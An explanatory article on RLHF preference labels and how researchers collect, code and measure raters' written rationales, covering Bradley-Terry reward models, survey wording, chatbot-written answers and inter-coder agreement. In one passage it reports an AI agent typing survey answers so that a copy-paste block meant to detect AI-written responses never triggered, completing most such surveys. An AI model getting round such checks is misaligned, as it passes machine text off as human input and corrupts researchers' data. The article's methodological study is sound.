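# Asking raters to explain their preference labels: what written rationales reveal, and whether asking changes the labels

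## Why a preference label needs an explanation

A preference label records which of two language model responses a person judged better. Companies that build language models collect these labels in large numbers and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, the people who give the labels, are also called annotators, labellers, judges or crowdworkers. Many are paid, and some are chatbot users who click on the answer they prefer.

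A preference label records which answer a rater chose but not why. If raters tend to pick long answers, a developer cannot tell from the labels whether the raters wanted the extra detail or were merely impressed by it. Some researchers therefore ask raters to explain their choices in writing, then sort the explanations into categories.

Preference labels are still widely used. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google (2026) includes human-preference data in its summary of the data behind its Gemini models. Lambert gives the usual justification in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

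### From a choice to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt and two responses to it, usually from the model in training or a closely related one. A rater reads both and picks one. Some interfaces ask the rater to grade the preference on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that makes the rater favor one response. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in early work. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a binary signal before training. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers tuning a model on their own data, describes the resulting record as a prompt, a pair of responses, and a mark showing which one the person preferred.

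Next, developers fit a reward model to many such records. A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater chooses response A over response B. On the right, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

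Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write out the quantity that the fitting makes as small as possible. Each labelled pair contributes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

and training adjusts the reward model to lower the sum over all pairs. The contribution is large when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and close to zero when the chosen one is well ahead. The effect, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, is to move the reward model's predicted win probabilities towards the win rates among human raters. If 73 raters out of 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or almost exactly 1.

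Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, the new probability of a response $y$ is proportional to the old one multiplied by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high reward. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the labels directly, but the question of what the labels mean applies to them too.

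### What the formula leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula takes only the rewards of the two answers as inputs, so it doesn't represent whether either answer is true, who chose between them, or how strongly the rater felt. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard method as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noise around a shared standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a pairwise choice may hide strength of feeling. If raters split 70 to 30, the formula produces the same gap in reward whether the 70 cared a great deal or hardly at all.

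Above all, a preference label has no place for the rater's reason. This matters because each label affects more than the pair it came from. A reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, and it can do so only by learning which properties tend to go with being chosen. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists some of what ends up in a single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, together with the rater's own psychology and culture. If raters usually choose long responses, the model can learn to reward length, even if they chose those responses for other reasons.

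Developers give raters instructions, sometimes many pages of them, but these often don't specify which reasons should decide a preference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data (2026)* observes that many labelling protocols underspecify the criteria for judging a response, especially when the raters are experts, and leave the reward model to learn those criteria implicitly.

### One label, three explanations

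Suppose a user asks what a jacket cost before a 20% discount brought it down to 80 dollars. Response A takes three paragraphs to explain what a discount is, work out that 20% of 80 is 16, add the 16 back, and conclude that the jacket definitely cost 96 dollars. Response B is one line, which says the jacket cost 100 dollars because 80 is 80% of 100. A rater picks A, even though B is right and taking 20% off 96 dollars leaves 76.80.

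She may have seen that 96 was wrong and still chosen A because she likes detail, and A sets out a method step by step while B hardly explains anything. She was asked which response was better, and she took "better" to mean "more fully explained". In that case the label accurately records what she values, and the developer should change the question. One option is to rank the criteria. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization (2026)* instructs raters to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses are otherwise tied. Another option is to ask for separate labels for correctness and explanation. Discarding her label would be a mistake, because many users also want to see the working.

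She may instead have missed the error. Suppose she wanted the correct answer but made the same mistake as A when she did the sum herself, adding the 20% back and getting 96. Telling her to put correctness first wouldn't help, because she already did. She needs a better way to check the responses' claims against a source, a calculation or her own knowledge. A reference answer beside the two responses would help, as would more time or a rater who is better at arithmetic. Extra raters can also help if each is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent. If each has a 30% chance of missing the error, a majority of three gets it wrong about 22% of the time and a majority of five about 16%.

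The remaining possibility is that she skipped the sum and took confidence as a sign of truth. A sounded sure, B was curt, and people who sound sure often know what they are talking about. This is a heuristic, a quick rule that replaces a harder judgment. The rule here relies on assertiveness, which is how confidently a response states its claims, whether or not they are true. Assertiveness is a surface feature, a property that a reader can see without checking the content, as are length, fluency and formatting. Neither a reference answer nor skill at arithmetic helps much if the rater doesn't use it to check the responses. The developer has to make checking hard to avoid, for instance by having raters work out their own answer before they see the responses, or else remove the cue by rewriting both responses in the same tone. Adding raters makes the label less reliable if most of them follow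 the same rule. If each independently has a 70% chance of siding with the confident answer, a majority of three will do so 78% of the time, outvoting the few who checked.

Training cannot separate these cases. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted gap is $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85, whether all 70 liked the detail, all 70 missed the error, or the group was a mixture. Training can magnify this gap. If the starting model gave the two responses equally often and $\beta$ is 5, the ideal trained model gives the wrong answer about 69 times as often as the right one.

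Developers sometimes treat a symptom without knowing its cause. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, combines its reward model with a linear length penalty, which reduces a response's reward in proportion to its length. Such a penalty would favour B in the jacket example, but it would favour B just as much if B were wrong. It would also do nothing about a short response that is confidently wrong, and where raters wanted to see the working, it would penalise responses for including it.

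A label is hard to interpret partly because it can serve different purposes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labels that serve as evidence about some fact from labels that give the rater a say in how the system should behave. It also describes a third kind, which extends the developer's own judgment to new cases. If labels are evidence about a fact, such as the price of a jacket, the developer should pick raters who know the subject, and agreement among them is a reasonable test of quality. If labels give raters a say, the raters should represent the public, and disagreement need not mean that anyone is wrong. Missing an error is therefore a failure only if the label was meant as evidence, and a liking for detail may be what the developer wanted to learn about. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) goes further, arguing that many labels do not record a genuine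 preference at all.

Comparing raters' labels does not show why they chose them either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) says it is difficult to tell whether disagreement on such tasks comes from differing opinions, low confidence or uneven quality of work. Agreement is no easier to interpret, since 70 raters can choose A for several unrelated reasons.

### Asking for the reason

The obvious way to learn why a rater chose a label is to ask for a rationale, a written reason for the choice, also called a justification or explanation. Rationales can be short. *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025) required professionals comparing slide presentations to write one to three sentences and choose up to three ready-made tags. *DesignPref* (2025) showed designers pairs of designs they had judged earlier, with their own choice marked, and asked for a brief rationale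 under each pair.

The rater of the jacket answers might write that A shows how to get the price while B just gives a number. She might write that she worked it out and 96 is right, which would show a researcher that she checked and where she went wrong. Or she might write that A seems to know what it is talking about. The label is the same in all three cases, but each reason suggests a different remedy. With several hundred rationales, a researcher can code them, which means assigning each to a category defined in advance in a written codebook, and count how often each kind of reason appears.

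Many rationales will be ambiguous. "A is more thorough" could come from a rater who values detail or from one who assumed that a thorough-looking answer was correct. Careful questions can reduce this ambiguity, but two other doubts would remain even if every rater wrote clearly and honestly.

One problem with written rationales is that raters may not know their own reasons. A rater's stated reason can differ from the operative reason, which is what actually decided the label, even when the rater is honest. A rater who preferred response A for its confident tone may, when asked why, look back over the response, notice the worked steps, and sincerely offer those as her reason. Psychologists have found people giving reasons for an option they had not chosen, an effect called choice blindness. The instructions can make the problem worse by supplying the words. If they told her to judge accuracy,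 "more accurate" is the easiest reply. A count of such replies measures how often raters cite accuracy, which may differ a good deal from how often accuracy decided the label.

The other doubt is that asking raters to explain a choice may change it, an effect called reactivity. A rater who knows she will have to justify her choice may do the sum after all, get 100 and choose B. Her label is then better, but it doesn't show why raters who weren't asked to explain keep choosing A. The request could also push her towards A, because a long response gives her more to cite in a written defence. To detect either shift, a researcher needs a label-only condition, a comparison group that gives labels and is never asked for reasons.

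Researchers can keep a request for an explanation from influencing the label by asking only after the rater has chosen, as *DesignPref* did, provided the rater didn't expect the request. But the longer they wait to ask, the less the rater may remember about how she decided, and the more she may have to reconstruct her reasons from the two responses.

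## How to ask raters for their reasons

### What form the reason takes

The most open way to ask is with an empty text box. Free text lets the rater of the jacket answers give a reason that nobody foresaw, such as that B was so curt that she suspected it was a guess. But it takes time to write, much of it is vague, and people who write easily will give more reasons than people who don't, whether or not they had more reasons for their choice. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, among others, use free text despite these drawbacks.

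A researcher can instead ask the rater to copy or highlight the words that decided her choice. This takes seconds, requires no writing skill, and ties the reason to a place in the response. But if she highlights "definitely cost 96 dollars", the researcher can't tell whether she chose the response for the number or for the word "definitely". She also can't highlight some reasons, such as one response's length or an explanation missing from the other.

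Checklist answers are the easiest to count, but raters may agree with whatever the list offers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with 21 language models and score the responses on a slider. After each conversation, participants took the response they had scored highest at the start and rated it on qualities such as good writing. They then rated matching statements that began "I chose this response because", from very unimportant to very important. For every quality except safety, the two sets of ratings correlated strongly, and both bunched near the top of the scale. People may choose responses for the qualities those responses have, but someone who liked a response and marked everything high would produce the same pattern. Having raters pick the one item that mattered most would at least prevent them from marking every reason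 as important.

A checklist is more thorough when raters apply it to each claim. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, raters marked each claim in an answer for support and relevance. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. OpenAI did not require raters to research the facts independently, so the marks record a check against the cited source but don't show whether the source was right.

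Another option is to ask for a separate reason for each criterion. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 1,242 response pairs built this way. For every pair, an annotator judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each judgment in writing. Butenko, who led the annotation, writes in *Modeling human preference* that the explanations were usually two or three sentences long. For truthfulness, annotators also had to check the claims and give sources.

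In November 2026, that dataset became the English part of a larger one, published in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), with 2,205 pairs in seven languages and 11,025 written reasons. One pair answers a question about the actor Chris Tucker's first film. For truthfulness, the rater named the film, pointed out the wrong titles in Response B and linked to Wikipedia. For safety, the rater wrote that neither response was harmful. For overall quality, the rater repeated the point about accuracy.

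Having raters judge each criterion separately shows conflicts that a single label hides. In 225 of the PRIMEAPE comparisons (about a tenth), raters favoured one response on one criterion and the other response on another. But the five reasons don't show which criterion decided the overall choice, and a rater who never thought about safety must still write something about it. The table gives the average length of the reasons in words.

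| Language | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2 | 26.2 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 32.7 |
| French | 52.8 | 25.9 | 32.2 | 21.4 | 52.7 |
| Hindi | 55.9 | 35.9 | 35.2 | 25.6 | 34.8 |
| Norwegian | 32.5 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 23.0 | 31.2 |
| Spanish | 35.0 | 33.5 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 29.9 |
| Urdu | 37.2 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 20.5 | 34.9 |
| Yoruba | 39.5 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
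| All | 35.5 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 20.8 | 33.7 |

Raters seem to write more when they have a difference to explain. Safety reasons are the shortest in every language, and raters called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties. French raters called 95.1% of naturalness comparisons ties and wrote about 26 words, while on relevance they called 4.9% ties and wrote about 53. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because 15 annotators covered all seven and one language's figures may reflect the habits of two or three writers.

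### Before, during or after the label

The *WebGPT* raters gave their reasons before their overall rating. They read both answers, marked the claims, and compared the answers on points such as unsupported information and coherence. This order suits OpenAI's aim of reducing noise in the labels, but not a study of raters who skip these checks, because it leads them through the checks before they choose.

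In PRIMEAPE, the text box for explaining each choice sits directly under it, and the question about overall quality comes last. By then the rater has written four explanations and may want her final choice to agree with them. She can also change an earlier choice she found hard to defend, and under the guidelines she is supposed to review her judgments before submitting. A researcher who uses this layout should log the first click as well as the final answer.

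Asking for a reason after the rater has chosen a label protects the label only if the rater can no longer change it or the researcher keeps the original. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had raters compare messages in which an AI agent might have disclosed private information. Each rater submitted a label and a written reason before seeing an AI-generated summary of the differences, and could then revise both. This kept the summary from influencing the first judgment, but the request for a reason could still have influenced it, since raters had already worked through a practice example and knew they would have to give one.

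Kirk and colleagues asked for reasons even later. Participants made their choice in the opening turn, but saw the "because" statements about it only when the conversation ended, after 3.4 turns on average. By then they had read more from the model they chose, which may have influenced the reasons they gave.

A rater can be surprised by the request only once, because after explaining one label she will expect to be asked about the next. One solution is to let her finish all her labels and then ask about the last pair, while she still remembers it. This yields only one reason per rater, so the study needs many more raters.

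### Required or optional

If reasons are optional, the raters who write them will tend to have a clear reason or strong feelings. A rater who picked A because it looked about right has little to say and will skip the box. Optional reasons are therefore poor evidence of how often raters use heuristics, although they cost less to collect and may contain less padding.

OpenAI combined the two approaches in *WebGPT*. For most of the project, raters had to complete every part of the comparison procedure 10% of the time, and only the final rating the other 90%. A compulsory sample lets a researcher see what raters would otherwise leave out. OpenAI trained the reward model on the final rating alone, and training it to predict some of the other answers as well did not significantly improve its accuracy.

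Asking for rationales on a sample of comparisons is usually enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Raters had to justify every choice in the training phase, but in the main phase the researchers asked for a justification in only 28% of annotations. If 30% of 400 randomly chosen rationales mention length, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, whether the 400 come from 4,000 comparisons or 400,000. The margin is wider if a few prolific raters wrote most of the rationales. Butenko limited annotators to 30 tasks a day partly because some people completed many more than others.

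### How much to write, and with what in view

Tamber and colleagues required reasons to be at least 12 words long. Raters who ticked a box to say that a message leaked or omitted something also had to describe, in at least six words, what it leaked or omitted. The second rule is more useful because it requires a particular fact. With a 12-word minimum, a rater whose complete reason is "I just liked the tone" must write seven more words, and will probably add merits that played no part in her choice. Asking for one or two sentences without enforcing a minimum avoids this, but some answers will be empty.

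The reason a rater gives also depends on what she can see while writing it. If she sees only the response she chose, she will describe its merits, which the other response may share. If she sees both, she can compare them, but she can also find differences she missed when choosing. The jacket rater, for example, might notice only then that B gives a different price.

Tamber and colleagues ran into a related problem because their raters saw the two messages but not the records that the agent had consulted. The raters mostly judged that a message omitted something when the other message included it, and they could hardly notice an omission common to both. Likewise, raters comparing two responses that share an error may never mention accuracy. To learn what a rater remembers, the researcher can hide both responses, ask her to name one claim that mattered, and then show the responses again.

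### Wording

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants an open question about the conversation as a whole. It began "what would an ideal interaction for you look like here?", then asked what was good, bad or missing, and what they would change. The answers averaged 29 words. This wording draws out complaints that a request for praise would miss. One participant wrote that "a conversation is a back and forth" and that the model had not asked any questions. This comment is useful to a developer, but it doesn't explain why the participant preferred one response to another.

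Raters for the Community Alignment dataset were asked to explain each choice separately. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* prints the general instructions in full but not the wording of the request for a reason, which it describes as an "open-ended natural language justification of their preference decision". The instructions told raters to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", and one rater preferred a response "for its measured advice". This instruction suits a dataset about differences in values, but it also means that if few reasons mention checking a fact, we can't infer much about how often raters checked facts. Raters had to write their reasons in English so that managers could audit the text, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. A rater with basic English would find it much easier to write "clear and helpful" than to explain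 a subtle reason.

The question "Why is the response you chose better?" invites praise because it presupposes that the response is better. It gives the jacket rater no natural place to add that she never did the sum.

"What did you check, and how?" is a question about what the rater did. A researcher can verify an answer such as "I took 20% off 96 and got 76.80" or a link to a source. But the question implies that the rater should have checked something, so she may report a check she never made, or start checking from the next pair onwards. It is therefore best asked at the end of the session, in words that make "nothing" an easy answer: "Did you check any claim, or did you go by your impression? Either is fine."

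Asking "What first made you lean towards one response?" makes it easier for raters to admit that a surface feature swayed them, because they don't have to defend a first impression. They can just answer, "It looked more complete." But the first impression may not decide the label. A rater may lean towards A, do the sum and switch to B, so this question needs a follow-up about whether anything changed her mind.

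Some of the wording in the annotators' reasons in the 2025 dataset may come from the guidelines they were given. Some annotators found naturalness hard to judge, so Butenko's team told them to look out for "AI-sounding" openings such as "Certainly!".

Researchers can also ask raters about their habits in general rather than about a particular label. In a questionnaire, OpenAI asked *WebGPT* contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks whether they had come up with "any shortcuts" for working faster, which is close to asking for their heuristics directly. Contractors may admit to a shortcut more readily when no particular judgment is in question, though they may still worry about keeping their jobs.

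### Time and pay

Written reasons make labelling slow. Butenko reports an average of 10 to 15 minutes for the five-criterion task, and Mikhailov and colleagues report 12 minutes for PRIMEAPE. The five reasons in PRIMEAPE total about 147 words, so a rater who types 40 words a minute spends almost four of those minutes typing. At the average pay of $25 an hour, each comparison costs $5, or $1 per reason, before review. The 2025 paper on the English part gives a lower average of $15 an hour. A *WebGPT* comparison took about 10 minutes even without five written explanations, because raters had to go through the references.

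Paying raters by the task rewards them for writing the shortest reason the system will accept. OpenAI paid its contractors by the hour instead. Hourly rates vary widely. PRISM paid £9, PrivacyAlign paid £10, and Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90, depending on the rater's country and education.

Time limits also affect which errors can be observed in a study. Under the PRIMEAPE guidelines, raters should reject any example that needs specialised knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking. This is a reasonable way to get dependable labels, but it removes many of the cases in which raters would be most tempted to trust a confident tone.

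### Generic and copied reasons

A rationale like "Response A is clearer and more helpful" would fit almost any pair. A simple test for such generic rationales is to shuffle a batch and ask a reader to match each one to its pair. Telling which response a rationale supports is much easier and shows less, because even "A is better" would pass that test. When Mikhailov and colleagues gave readers 75 human rationales without the responses, the readers recovered the rater's choice from 99% of them.

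Researchers can easily find copied phrases by comparing the rationale with the two responses. The PRIMEAPE guidelines forbid copying from the responses, but a short quotation followed by a comment can be the most specific kind of reason, so researchers should look for copied text with nothing added. The same sentence repeated for many different pairs is a clearer warning sign.

Some teams remove raters who write poor reasons. Tamber and colleagues had a language model flag vague explanations, reviewed the raters with many flags by hand, and deleted all the work of those they confirmed were doing poor work. The Community Alignment team had people grade samples of the explanations, and removed more than 350 raters for failing various quality checks. These rules make sense for a training dataset, but in a study of raters' heuristics they can remove the people the study is about, since a rater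 who goes by tone may have nothing more specific to write than "it sounded right".

### Reasons written by a chatbot

A rater can also paste both responses into a chatbot and ask for a reason, which may look better than anything she would have written. In the PRIMEAPE study, Mikhailov and colleagues had language models choose between responses and explain their choices. When a model disagreed with the human label, readers could still tell from 87% of its explanations which response it had chosen. A chatbot could fluently defend A in the jacket example if told to, so a coherent reason is no evidence that a person had it in mind.

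Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how many participants used chatbots to answer a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They logged copying and pasting, and flagged participants who both copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted to using a chatbot. They flagged 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific, a recruitment platform aimed at academic researchers, and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Amazon Mechanical Turk. With only 50 participants, the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have clicked at random when asked about AI. Raters who must write five explanations per pair may be more tempted to use a chatbot than people who answer a few questions about drones.

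Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they attributed to a language model. They relied most on two signs, an AI-like style and unusually fast work (64% each). They also mentioned generic or overly fluent text (43%), close similarity between different workers' answers (32%) and leftover formatting marks (32%).

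Speed is a doubtful sign. The participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. A warning for work that takes under 90 seconds, which Tamber and colleagues used, will catch people who click through without reading but miss someone who spends three minutes copying text between two windows.

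Minimum lengths are even less effective against answers written by chatbots. In the drone survey, suspected chatbot answers to one open question had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the other answers. A 15-word minimum would have rejected at least half of the other answers and accepted at least half of the suspected ones. The suspected answers also covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the others, and were more similar to each other. In a set of rationales, this would inflate the number of reasons per rater and make raters appear to agree.

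Blocking copy and paste stops the easiest way to submit a chatbot's text, but Xu and Malkin found that it did not produce good answers on Mechanical Turk. Poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or a reply on an unrelated subject, came from 29.4% of participants. Another 13.7% left no keystroke data, which suggests that they had disabled the code behind the block. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot. A block cannot catch someone who retypes the text, and it does not catch every AI agent that fills in forms by itself. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent typed its answers without triggering a paste event and completed 18 of 30 surveys that had the block.

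Recording pastes is more informative than preventing them, provided that participants consent to it. A plain request not to use AI is easy to add and may deter agents more reliably than people. The Claude agent refused all 30 surveys that included this request. Among people on Prolific, the flagged share fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. A rater who pastes text may still have written her own reason and used a chatbot only to correct the grammar. Raters have less reason to do this if they can write in their own language and are told that mistakes don't matter.

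If a written reason looks suspicious, the label beside it may be unreliable too. In the drone survey, 67.4% of the flagged participants passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. Chatbots answer that question correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through everything else themselves. The safest course is to keep the suspicious records, mark them, and run the analysis with and without them.

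## How to code the reasons

After marking the suspicious records, a researcher has to sort several hundred short rationales into categories and count them. The counts will depend on how the coders distinguish the categories, such as a rationale about accuracy from one that only praises a response. Most of the work is therefore writing rules for these distinctions and testing whether a second person, given only the rules, would code the same rationales the same way.

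### Drafting and testing a codebook

Coding starts with a random sample of perhaps 100 rationales. Two people read them separately and note each one's reason in a few words, then compare notes and merge descriptions that mean the same thing. Categories from earlier research, such as a list of nine aspects for long answers, can save time, but the coders should still read a sample because raters may give reasons that nobody has listed.

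Each category then needs a definition that a stranger could apply. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of language models that repair software, gives each category's meaning, the evidence a coder must find and the cases that are hard to place. *LiTEx* (2025) is a good model for the wording. It covers explanations in natural language inference, where people read one sentence and decide whether, given that sentence, a second must be true, must be false or could be either. Each of its eight categories has a yes-or-no question and an instruction about what to look for, and pairs of similar examples show the boundaries between categories. "Tall and short are not the same" goes under semantic reasoning because it contrasts the meanings of two words. An explanation that nobody can be tall and short at once goes under logical conflict because it depends on one property excluding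 the other.

The codebook also has to define what coders count. LiTEx split long explanations into parts, which turned 3,006 explanations into 3,108, and gave each part one category. The percentages then add up to 100, but if a part still contains two reasons, the coder has to decide which one matters more. For preference rationales, it is safer to have coders mark each category yes or no and allow several yeses. The codebook also needs a rule for blank and useless answers. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) left blank answers out of the total, but kept typed non-answers such as "NA" and coded them as uncodable.

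Coders shouldn't see the label. Coders who know that a rater chose the wrong answer may read "A is thorough" as a sign of carelessness, but they may read the same words as a sign that she checked if they know she chose the right one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked people why they preferred one of three AI advisers, then shuffled the answers and kept the choices in a separate key that no coder saw. Many preference rationales reveal the choice, but the researcher can still hide which response was correct and who wrote the rationale.

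The two coders now work separately through a fresh sample, since the codebook was built around the old one. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when users push them, tested a codebook on 198 transcripts that had supplied none of its examples. In the adviser study, by contrast, a language model drafted the codebook from all 95 answers, and three models then applied it to the same 95.

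Where the coders disagree, they revise the definition, merge two categories or drop one, and then test again on new rationales. Once agreement is good enough, they stop changing the definitions and code all the rationales, including the early samples. One coder can do most of this final coding while the other codes a random portion as a check. Coders should get the rationales in random order, because otherwise a coder growing stricter over the weeks may look like a difference between groups of raters.

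### Four things a rationale may contain

For a study of heuristics, the codebook should separate four things that are easy to run together.

The coder records which criteria, if any, each rationale contains. A criterion is a quality on which the rater compared the responses, such as accuracy or detail, so "A is better" contains none.

A criterion counts as decisive if the rater writes that it settled her choice ("what decided it was...") or outweighed something else ("B is clearer, but A is right"). Being the only criterion mentioned isn't enough, because a rater who has only one sentence may give whichever reason is easiest to put into words.

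A rationale counts as evidence of checking if the rater identifies a particular claim and describes testing it, whether by calculation, against a source or from her own knowledge. "I checked the facts" doesn't count because it identifies no claim. "96 is wrong" identifies a claim but no test, so a strict codebook would exclude it. A mistaken test still counts, because the code records whether the rater describes testing a claim, not whether she got it right. She may, however, describe a calculation she never did. Coders need a separate comparison with the response to establish whether it contains the claim she mentions.

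Finally, a rater may cite a surface feature as proof that a response is correct, as in "A is so detailed that it must be right." Merely liking the feature, as in "A is nice and detailed," doesn't count. Trusting A because it has a link also counts, unless the rater says she opened the link.

Here are six invented rationales for the jacket answers, coded by these rules.

| Rationale | Criterion named | Marked as decisive | Evidence of checking | Surface feature as proof |
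|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A is more accurate." | Correctness | No | No | No |
| 2. "A is more informative and easier to understand." | Detail, clarity | No | No | No |
| 3. "Both are easy to follow. What decided it is that 20% off 100 is 80, so B is right." | Clarity, correctness | Correctness | Yes | No |
| 4. "I added 20% of 80 to 80 and got 96, so A is right." | Correctness | No | Yes | No |
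| 5. "What settled it was how sure A sounded. It must know the answer." | Assertiveness, correctness | Assertiveness | No | Yes |
| 6. "A is more thorough, and I checked it." | Detail | No | No | No |

Coders are most likely to disagree on rationales 4 and 6. In rationale 4, "so A is right" sounds decisive, but the rater never says that being right settled her choice. In rationale 6, the rater says she checked, but not what she checked or how. The codes also distinguish the rater who tested a claim by a wrong method (rationale 4) from the one who tested nothing (rationale 5), though either could have written rationale 1.

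### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of rationales that two coders code alike. It can mislead, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders look for evidence of checking in 100 rationales. Both say yes to 30 and both say no to 50. They split on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to 10 of them. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder has said yes 40 times and no 60 times, so if they had handed out those answers at random, they would both say yes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both say no with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is

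$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

The coders achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, though these ranges are only conventions.

Kappa doesn't show whether the coders find a category equally often. If the same coder had found evidence of checking in all 20 disputed rationales, that coder's rate would be 50% and the other's 30%, yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.60. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the LiTEx categories to two more collections of explanations. On a test sample of 100 from one collection, two coders reached a kappa of 0.83, but one put 6 explanations under semantic reasoning and the other put 16. A report of how common a reason is should give both coders' frequencies beside kappa.

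When a category is rare, two coders can agree on most responses without identifying it reliably. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how language models credit different nations in historical answers, two AI coders agreed on 97% of responses, but kappa was only 0.60. The category of interest appeared in about 5% of responses, so coders who nearly always said no would agree most of the time anyway. If few raters describe a check, coding for evidence of checking will have the same problem, and the researcher will need a larger test sample.

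Researchers also have to measure agreement for each code, because the average can be high even when agreement on one code is poor. The two coders in the software study reached agreement of 0.82 on one set of labels and 0.49 on another. The AI coders in the adviser study had a kappa of 0.96 over all codes, but 0.67 for the code covering general quality. Vague praise is common in preference rationales as well, so this code deserves particular attention.

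Coders usually resolve their disagreements by discussion, but they should report the kappa from before that discussion. In the study of pushy users, human agreement on 50 transcripts, measured with a statistic related to kappa, rose to 0.79 after the codebook's author ruled on disputed cases. *Conduct Under Pressure* acknowledges that this figure mostly measures how consistent one person's rulings were.

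### Correcting a frequency for coding errors

Even a good coder makes errors, and these can shift a category's frequency. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of rationales truly in the category that the coder finds, and specificity is the share of the others that the coder correctly leaves out. If $\pi$ is the true frequency, the observed frequency $p$ consists of the cases found plus the false alarms:

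$$p = \pi \cdot \text{sens} + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{spec})$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two people who published it in 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

With an observed frequency of 40%, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the estimated true frequency is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. Suppose 429 of 1,000 rationales belong in the category. The coder finds about 343 of them, missing 86, and wrongly adds about 57 of the other 571. These errors largely offset each other, so the coder's total is 400, close to the true 429.

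Misses and false alarms don't cancel when a category is rare. If only 5% of rationales belonged in the category, the same coder would report 13.5%, and most of those cases would be false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme example from content moderation. When one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand inflates the measured frequency by about 90%.

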